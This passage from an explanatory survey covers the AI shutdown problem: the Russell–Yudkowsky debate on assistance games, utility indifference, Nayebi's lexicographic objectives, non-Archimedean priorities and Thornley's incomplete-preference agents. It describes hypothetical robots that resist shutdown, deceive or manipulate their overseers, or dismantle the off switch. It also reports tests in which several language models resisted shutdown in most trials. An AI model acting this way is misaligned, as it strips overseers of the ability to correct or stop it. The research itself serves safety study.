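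Astral Codex Ten had objected that learning values only moves the problem up a level, since somebody must still get the rule for learning them right the first time. Russell compared this to being asked for the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing a square-root algorithm and proving it correct is real progress, even though it is not the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. But he denied that this helps with shutdown, because if the designers leave out one line of the rule, the finished AI will not let them put it back.

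The two problems differ because anyone can check a square root by multiplying it by itself, but nobody has a similar check for a rule that infers values. In Carey's example, the programmers did not know that they had reversed a sign.

### Whether the uncertainty lasts

Russell next replies that a robot that is still uncertain will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He adds that Yudkowsky's extra option, to stay on and keep learning, is an action like any other, so the robot should propose it and let people decide unless it is sure they will accept it. They might object if the robot were using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. If staying on were guaranteed to be harmless, he sees no reason to worry about it.

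For one decision and a rational human, this is Theorem 1 with "keep observing" as the proposed action. The reply is weaker if people make mistakes or the robot has a long future, as the 100-round game showed. It also assumes that the robot is right about what counts as harmless. Yudkowsky answered that the robot stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which may be well before it is certain. He added that the robot can foresee this and protect itself in the meantime.

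Defenders of assistance games also argue that a robot with a great deal at stake would have reason to take its time learning. If it had a billion years to work for humanity, spending a thousand of them on one question would use a millionth of its time. That would be worthwhile if the answer had more than about a one-in-a-million chance of doubling what the robot achieves. This is a good answer to the fear that a robot will stop asking too early, as long as the robot knows which questions to ask.

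People's preferences also change. When Filan suggested that a robot would eventually learn everything human behaviour could teach it, Hadfield-Menell replied that this need not be true if preferences drift. Suppose a robot knows exactly what its owner wants today but thinks there is a 10% chance that her wishes will have reversed by its next decision. It will then be at most 90% sure that a plan is good. By the rule for equal stakes, it will keep deferring to anyone who errs less than 10% of the time, however long it has known her. Neither kind of continuing uncertainty would change the behaviour of the robot in Carey's game, because it prefers the risky action for both values of θ.

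### Whether a correct AI needs an off switch

Some defenders accept that the robot will eventually stop deferring but deny that this is a fault. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that if designers had set up the inference correctly, and the robot had really removed its uncertainty, they arguably would not need an off switch. Pressing it would then be a mistake, and a robot that ignored the press would be doing what its owner really wanted.

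Yudkowsky agrees that a perfect rule for learning values would produce an AI that can safely be left to act on its own, which he calls a "Sovereign". He objects that this AI would still not be corrigible. Designers want corrigibility because they expect to get the rule wrong.

Carey's game shows that the reply is not enough, because it addresses the 90% of robots that work, and the button is there for the other 10%. A faulty robot is as confident as a working one, so people can't use a robot's confidence to tell which kind they have.

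The designers can allow for the possibility that the robot is overconfident. In the example at the start of this section, deferring loses 0.4 on average if the robot's 99% confidence is accurate and gains 3.5 if the true figure is 60%. If these are the only two possibilities, the designers should want the robot to defer unless they are more than about 90% sure that its confidence is justified. The robot gives no weight to the second possibility, so that possibility gives it no reason to defer.

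Filan told Hadfield-Menell he had a similar worry about a robot that calculates whether a shutdown order is informative enough to follow. The robot might be wrong about what he wants, and its mistakes might be impossible to undo. He would have preferred "uncalculated deference", in which the robot obeys even when it thinks obeying is a bad idea. Hadfield-Menell said the choice depends on how well the designers think they have identified what matters to the decision. Calculated deference suits a self-driving car, because its designers may have done this well and a passenger who suddenly has to take over may drive worse than the car. When designers are less sure, or the robot's model may be missing features, he would have the robot defer as a general policy for a long initial period. He also thought it was probably a mistake to build systems that end up behaving as perfectly rational agents.

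This is a substantial concession, because the point at which the robot may stop deferring now depends on the designers' confidence in their own work. In the original argument, that point was supposed to follow from the robot's uncertainty.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that Yudkowsky's replies succeed if an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct, and that Russell's succeed otherwise. Carey's games show that a single error in the code can produce such a model. They do not show how likely this is, or whether the resulting goal would usually be as far from human values as Yudkowsky expects. But the case for a working off switch does not require his pessimism, because in the calculation above, an 11% chance that the robot is overconfident is enough to justify one.

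### People without a single utility function

In *The Specification Trap*, which first appeared in December 2025, Spizzirri (2026) rejects the assumption, usually shared by both sides of this debate, that there is a right answer for the robot to find. Spizzirri draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality, mercy and loyalty have no common measure. A utility function ranks every outcome on one scale, so if Berlin is right, no utility function can completely represent a person's values, and a robot that looks for one will fail however good its data are.

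Spizzirri names assistance games among the methods that make this mistake. They treat the existence of a utility function as a technical assumption and use the human's behaviour to estimate its details. Spizzirri argues that the assumption is a claim about values, and that it is false. Records of what people choose also do not establish what they ought to choose, because the same choice may come from deep conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding.

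Scott Alexander had made a lighter version of the point on Astral Codex Ten. After a day of writing and rewriting his article, he wondered whether an observer should infer that he liked to write and delete things while frowning at the keyboard.

A robot that falsely assumes a person's preferences fit one fixed scale can misread a shutdown order. Suppose that Alice must often choose between weekends with her family and trips that matter to her work. She thinks neither is better overall and wants to decide each time. She chooses her family seven times out of ten. The robot concludes that she prefers her family and that her three choices of work were mistakes, which it takes as evidence that she is unreliable. The next time she cancels a family weekend, it may treat the cancellation as a fourth mistake and keep the booking.

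A natural response is to give the robot several goals with no fixed exchange rate between them, as Benavoli and colleagues did with taste and health. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also moves away from the usual single utility function, and models the shutdown problem as a kind of assistance game. Someone has incomplete preferences when they neither rank one of two options above the other nor consider them equally good. Spizzirri calls this approach a real improvement but argues that it only postpones the problem. When the robot acts, it must pick an option by weighting the goals after all, choosing arbitrarily, or asking a person. Asking every time is impractical for a system that makes many decisions.

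For the off switch, though, people want the robot to ask. The off-switch game also needs much less than a complete utility function. Alice only has to say whether she prefers this plan or having the robot off, which many people can do even if they could never rank all their values. The criticism is more serious for a robot that learns over a long period and then acts on its conclusions, because it represents those conclusions as a single θ.

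Spizzirri's last argument is that the meaning of values changes as AI changes the world. For example, a designer might define consent as a user's explicit approval. If an assistant later becomes good at winning people's trust, users may approve things they would otherwise have refused, and the definition no longer separates free consent from manipulated consent. Drifting preferences in Hadfield-Menell's sense would not fully capture this, since the robot would be measuring the changes on a scale that no longer fit.

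Spizzirri objects only to specifications that have stopped responding to the people they are meant to serve. The objection applies even to a CIRL robot that is still learning. Its estimate of θ keeps changing, but the list of possible values for θ and the rule for interpreting what people do stay as the designers wrote them, however long the robot learns.

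## Adding an explicit shutdown rule to an assistance agent

An error in a CIRL robot's built-in assumptions can remove its reason to accept shutdown. One response is to keep preference learning for ordinary tasks, such as booking hotels, and give the robot a separate reason to accept shutdown. Carey's hard-coded robot was the simplest version, and it worked only while the robot could not bypass the button. More elaborate designs also try to remove the robot's incentive to look for a way to bypass it.

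### Utility indifference

In 2010 Stuart Armstrong suggested compensating an agent for being shut down, so that it loses nothing when somebody presses the button. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe the method with two utility functions: Uₙ for ordinary work and Uₛ, which rewards shutting down when told to. Suppose the agent takes an action a, and people then press the button or leave it alone. Following Soares and colleagues, the agent's utility is

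- Uₙ if nobody presses, and
- Uₛ + E[Uₙ | a, no press] − E[Uₛ | a, press] if somebody does.

The last two terms are the compensation. When the agent averages over both cases, the probability of a press cancels out, and the action's expected utility is E[Uₙ | a, no press].

In the earlier button example, honest work was worth 10 and obeying the button was worth 4. The compensation is therefore 6, and the agent expects 10 however likely the button is to be pressed. If it deceives or provokes its programmers, its work is worth only 9, the compensation falls to 5, and it expects 9. So it has no reason to do either, even if Uₙ is a bad description of what people want.

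The balance has to be exact, however. If an approximate calculation sets the compensation at 5.9, the agent loses 0.1 with each press, and it will prevent presses whenever doing so would lose it less than that. If the compensation is 6.1, the agent gains 0.1 with each press and will try to cause them. When the work is worth 10,000, a 1% error leaves an incentive of 100 to prevent or cause a press.

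Even an exact balance gives the agent no reason to keep the button working. Carey suggests that the agent might find another use for the button's parts. If the scrap is worth 0.01, dismantling the button raises the agent's expected utility from 10 to 10.01. Designers could instead set the compensation equal to what the agent would get by avoiding the button, but then the agent is indifferent between its options and the theory no longer determines what it does. If the agent had to defer to the human in ties, it would defer wherever it could shut down, so it would never decide anything for itself there. Holtman (2019) notes in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* that Soares and colleagues proved that their own designs fail the requirement about successor agents.

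The formula also makes the agent plan as though nobody will press the button. It will not turn off the stove as a precaution against being shut down, because the compensation cancels any gain from doing so. It may even arrange for presses to coincide with bad luck. Suppose it holds a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning 1,000. If it arranges for someone to press the button whenever the ticket loses, "no press" implies a win, and the arrangement is worth 1,000 instead of 10 under this version of the formula.

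*Absolutist AI* (2023) proposes strict duties instead of this balancing. The agent may prefer that nobody presses the button, but it has a duty not to interfere and another to comply. It will still look for loopholes, so designers have to state the duties precisely and properly train the agent to follow them.

### Nayebi's five objectives

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves a theorem about duties of this kind. It first considers an agent that maximises a single stream of rewards. The agent can switch itself off, which earns 0 from then on, or rewire its reward to a constant more than twice as large as anything it could otherwise earn. For example, if the agent can earn at most 10 per step without rewiring and the discount factor is 0.9, those rewards are worth at most 100 in total, while a rewired reward of 21 per step is worth 210. The agent can also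 enter states that people consider catastrophic but that its reward function scores above zero. Nayebi proves that no single reward function meets all the 2015 requirements in every environment of this kind.

The result follows almost directly from the assumption that rewiring yields more reward than any other action. That assumption is fair for an agent that values the reward signal itself. A CIRL robot never sees the reward and is trying to increase the human's actual reward, so changing a signal would not help it.

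Nayebi's alternative scores the robot on five separate objectives:

1. Deference: +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, −1 for acting unasked or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything it tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: a penalty of up to 1 for changing how well other goals could be achieved later.
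5. Usefulness: the value of the task, between −B and B. Preference learning belongs here.

The robot maximises a weighted sum of the five, and the theorem specifies how far apart the weights must be. If B is 10 and the caution penalty is always either 0 or 1, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are enough. A robot that waits then scores at least 43 − 22 − 21 − 10 = −10, even if it does badly on everything else. A robot that acts unasked scores at most −43 + 22 + 10 = −11, so the robot always waits.

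Nayebi proves this for a version of the partially observable off-switch game in which the robot can also send messages. Every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids side effects, and only then pursues the task. The theorem holds whatever each player can see and however often the human makes mistakes, so it covers cases where plain CIRL robots stop deferring.

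It does this by rewarding the robot directly for asking. The rules of the game also make the robot stop once the human answers "off", so the theorem shows that the robot will ask but assumes that the switch will work.

The guarantee can make the robot less useful. In the first file example, the robot now also asks about legacy code, and the expected payoff falls from 1.75 to 1 unless the robot can tell the human which code it has written. Over many rounds, it has to seek approval for every action, like the household robot that asks before touching a cushion.

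Accepting shutdown does not make a robot beneficial either. In Nayebi's example, an action is worth −2 and shutdown is worth −1, but the human approves everything, so a perfectly obedient robot's behavior results in a value of −2. To guarantee that people do not lose on average, Nayebi borrows two conditions from Carey and Everitt: the human stops any action she expects to be worse than shutdown, and shutdown is worth at least 0 on average.

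### A large weight and a strict priority

Nayebi calls the five objectives "lexicographic", meaning that they are ranked as letters are in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first is the same. A weighted sum behaves like this only as long as the task stays within the bound B. With the weights above, the robot scores 86 more on deference by asking than by acting. Suppose it is sure a plan is good but expects the human to refuse it by mistake 5% of the time:

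| Value of the plan | Expected loss from asking | Weighted sum | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | Asks | Asks |
| 1,000 | 50 | Asks | Asks |
| 10,000 | 500 | Acts unasked | Asks |

Designers can restore the guarantee by capping the task score at 10, but the robot then treats a plan worth 10,000 like one worth 10.

Strict priority avoids this problem, but it can stop the robot from working for the sake of a negligible gain in switch access. Suppose that a robot could halve the chance of the switch failing, from two in a billion to one in a billion, by guarding it all day. If switch access has strict priority over the task, the robot guards the switch and never does any work. With a weight of 23 instead, the improvement is worth only about 0.00000002, so the robot does its work. A robot with strict priorities therefore needs a rule that treats tiny differences as ties, and its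 designers have to choose the threshold.

Nayebi also allows for errors in the learned scores and in the robot's planning. With the weights above, if the total score is never wrong by more than 0.01 and planning loses at most 0.01, the chance that the robot acts unasked, lies or causes avoidable side effects is at most about 12%. Larger gaps between the weights would lower this bound. The paper's abstract describes the scoring error as an average, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any situation. The difference matters because a model that is accurate on average may still be badly wrong in the rare case where somebody needs the switch.

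For longer tasks, adjusting the weights is enough only if the discount factor is below 1/2, or below 1/3 when the caution penalty is always 0 or 1. At 1/3, a reward five steps away counts for 0.4% of its value, so the robot hardly plans ahead. For robots with higher discount factors, Nayebi proposes capping the rewards.

Any robot the first one builds is safe if it inherits the same five objectives. If an attacker rewrites those objectives, no general procedure can determine whether the altered robot will ever misbehave. Nayebi proves this by describing a robot that misbehaves only if a given program eventually stops, which no algorithm can predict for all programs. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but the test in the proof passes any robot whose estimated failure rate is below a quarter, so it could pass one that fails in a tenth of runs.

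Nayebi acknowledges that the suggested measures of honesty and side effects work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) but would need much richer data for agents that work for hours. Setting the weights automatically and handling continuous actions, such as a robot arm's movements, also remain unsolved.

### Shutdown instructions in an assistance game

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon reach strict priority from within the theory of assistance games. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, they add a shutdown instruction to the options that the human has preferences about. The instruction affects what the robot does only if the value of being off depends on it. If that value were fixed and the task were worth 10, the robot would ignore the instruction, staying on if being off were worth 4 and shutting down if it were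 worth 20.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* illustrates this kind of conditional preference with a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but prefers to drop it once told to.

A task that seems valuable enough can still outweigh any finite value assigned to obedience. If obeying is worth 1,000, a robot that thinks its task is worth 2,000 keeps working. Ordinary numbers have the Archimedean property, so enough small gains add up to more than any large one. Benavoli and colleagues use utilities without this property, so that no amount of ordinary benefit makes up for evading a shutdown instruction. They acknowledge that a preference that depends on the instruction is hard to learn from preference data.

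A rule that requires only obedience also leaves the robot with a reason to influence what the human says. Obedience is the robot's highest priority, but it obeys equally well whether it is told to stay on and does so or is told to shut down and does so. It does better on its task if it stays on, so it has a reason to get the human to tell it to stay on. Preventing this requires a further rule, such as Nayebi's requirement of honesty or the non-interference duty in *Absolutist AI*.

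Writing the priority into a prompt does not guarantee that a model will follow it either. In tests described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Asking them to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply, so some of it may have come from confusion about the task.

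Benavoli and colleagues also argue that a robot should let people say they cannot compare two options. Someone forced to choose between two answers she cannot rank, as people often are in RLHF, may choose differently on different days, and the robot will take this as evidence that she makes mistakes. In the second hotel example, Rob did not ask Alice if her estimated error rate was above about 1.2%.

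### Thornley's incomplete preferences

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, puts the incompleteness into the agent's own preferences. Utility indifference relies on a balance that the smallest gain upsets, as when someone indifferent between two identical cups of coffee takes whichever comes with an extra penny. Thornley relies instead on a lack of preference that small gains leave in place. If Alice cannot rank a family weekend against a work trip, adding ten pounds to the trip will not settle the matter.

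Thornley's agent has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. If it will be shut down at noon, it may prefer making three paperclips before then to making two, but it has no preference between a shutdown at noon and one at midnight. Under further assumptions about competent choice, Thornley proves that the agent never gives up anything it values to change how long it runs. The intuition is that someone with no preference among the flavours on an ice-cream wheel would not bribe the seller to bias the spin.

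In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow a shutdown or resist it. If it allows the shutdown, there is a 10% chance that it keeps running for a second step. If it resists, that chance rises to 90%, but it loses one paperclip.

| Option | Paperclips if it stops early | Paperclips if it runs longer | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
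| Resist, with evidence of power | 0 | 10 | 9.0 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because 1.8 is more than 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length and finds that allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip in both cases, so it allows shutdown. The argument works even when the goal is a foolish one, such as making paperclips.

It depends on resistance using up resources the agent could have spent on its goal, which Thornley thinks is almost always true. One exception is an agent that builds a factory on top of its off switch because that is the best site, which Thornley would address by having several switches. The last row of the table shows another exception, in which the agent reasons that if it resists and survives, it must be powerful enough to make ten paperclips. Resisting is then better in one column and worse in the other, so the agent may resist.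 Thornley replies that surviving after very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put too little effort into resisting to have much chance of success.

When one option is better at one run length and worse at another, Thornley has the agent add up each option's values across the lengths, ignoring how likely each length is. The agent can then give up $1 now for $3 later, because 0 + 3 is more than 1 + 1. But it makes the same choice even with a 99% chance of being shut down before the $3 arrives, when the investment is worth only $0.03 on average. Designers can reduce this problem by giving less weight to long runs during training.

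The online post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* objects that incomplete preferences tend to become complete, and that a single reward signal presumably cannot train an agent to have incomplete ones. An agent with incomplete preferences, unable to rank A against B, might swap A for B and then B for a slightly worse version of A. It can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies with theorems against the claim that agents with incomplete preferences must choose strategies that leave them worse off.

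Thornley's earlier paper, *The Shutdown Problem*, suggests lowering an agent's reward during training when it repeatedly chooses runs of the same length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way to collect coins on small grids, and that the agents did nearly as well as possible for each length while choosing between lengths at random.

The same paper objects that a longer run is often worth having. In its example, an agent can either collect one coin and stop after two steps, or press a button that gives it three more steps and collect both coins. Cullen's agents choose at random, no matter how many coins the longer run would bring. A household robot built on Thornley's principle would not spend a minute plugging itself in to keep running, so its owner would have to charge it.

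### Which part has to be right

The designs differ in which component has to be correct:

| Design | What must be right for the off switch to work | What can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CIRL | The possible values of θ, the prior and the model of human error | The current estimate of θ |
| Utility indifference | The compensation, on every route, including those that avoid the button | The ordinary goal |
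| Nayebi's weighted objectives | The safety scores, the bound B and the switch itself | The task score, within B |
| Strict priority for instructions | Recognition of the instruction, the order of priorities and a rule against influencing the human | Preferences about ordinary tasks |
| Thornley's proposal | The lack of preference between lengths, and resistance having a price | Preferences between runs of equal length |

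Carey argued for designs that depend on "one small verified module" instead of a whole prior and reward function. The advantage is greatest if the two parts fail independently. If 10% of robots have a faulty reward function, as in Carey's games, and a separate shutdown module fails 1% of the time, both fail in only 0.1% of robots. In a plain CIRL robot, the same fault can make the plan dangerous and make the robot ignore the order to stop.

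None of these designs fully achieves that independence. Nayebi's scores are learned, so the same gap in the training data could affect both the task and the safety scores. The lack of preference in Thornley's design also comes from training, and might not carry over to situations unlike the training grids. The designs can also be combined with CIRL. A robot could use preference learning for Nayebi's fifth objective or to rank Thornley's runs of equal length, and it could still learn something about the plan from a press of the off switch.

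### Obeying mistaken commands

A robot that always obeys will follow mistaken commands. In the second hotel example, if Alice errs 5% of the time, asking her every time is worth 38.45, compared with 40 for booking at once. Requiring Rob to always ask therefore loses 1.55 per booking if his beliefs are accurate. Requiring him to obey when she interrupts, but not to ask first, would usually lose less because she has fewer chances to make a mistake.

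Obeying every shutdown command causes larger losses where stopping is dangerous. A self-driving car that did so would stop in traffic if a toddler told it to. Designers can reduce this risk by limiting whose commands count and by making "off" mean pulling over safely, but they then have to get both the list of authorised people and the stopping procedure right. Nayebi's guarantee of net benefit would not cover the car unless shutdown was harmless on average.

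*Revisiting the shutdown problem* calls such losses a "safety tax" and argues that whether to accept it depends on how likely dangerous resistance is. It finds the existing arguments about that likelihood incomplete. The tax can be worth accepting even if such resistance is rare. A rule that Rob must always ask loses 1.55 per booking, so it is worthwhile if it prevents a loss of 10,000 at least once in about 6,450 bookings.
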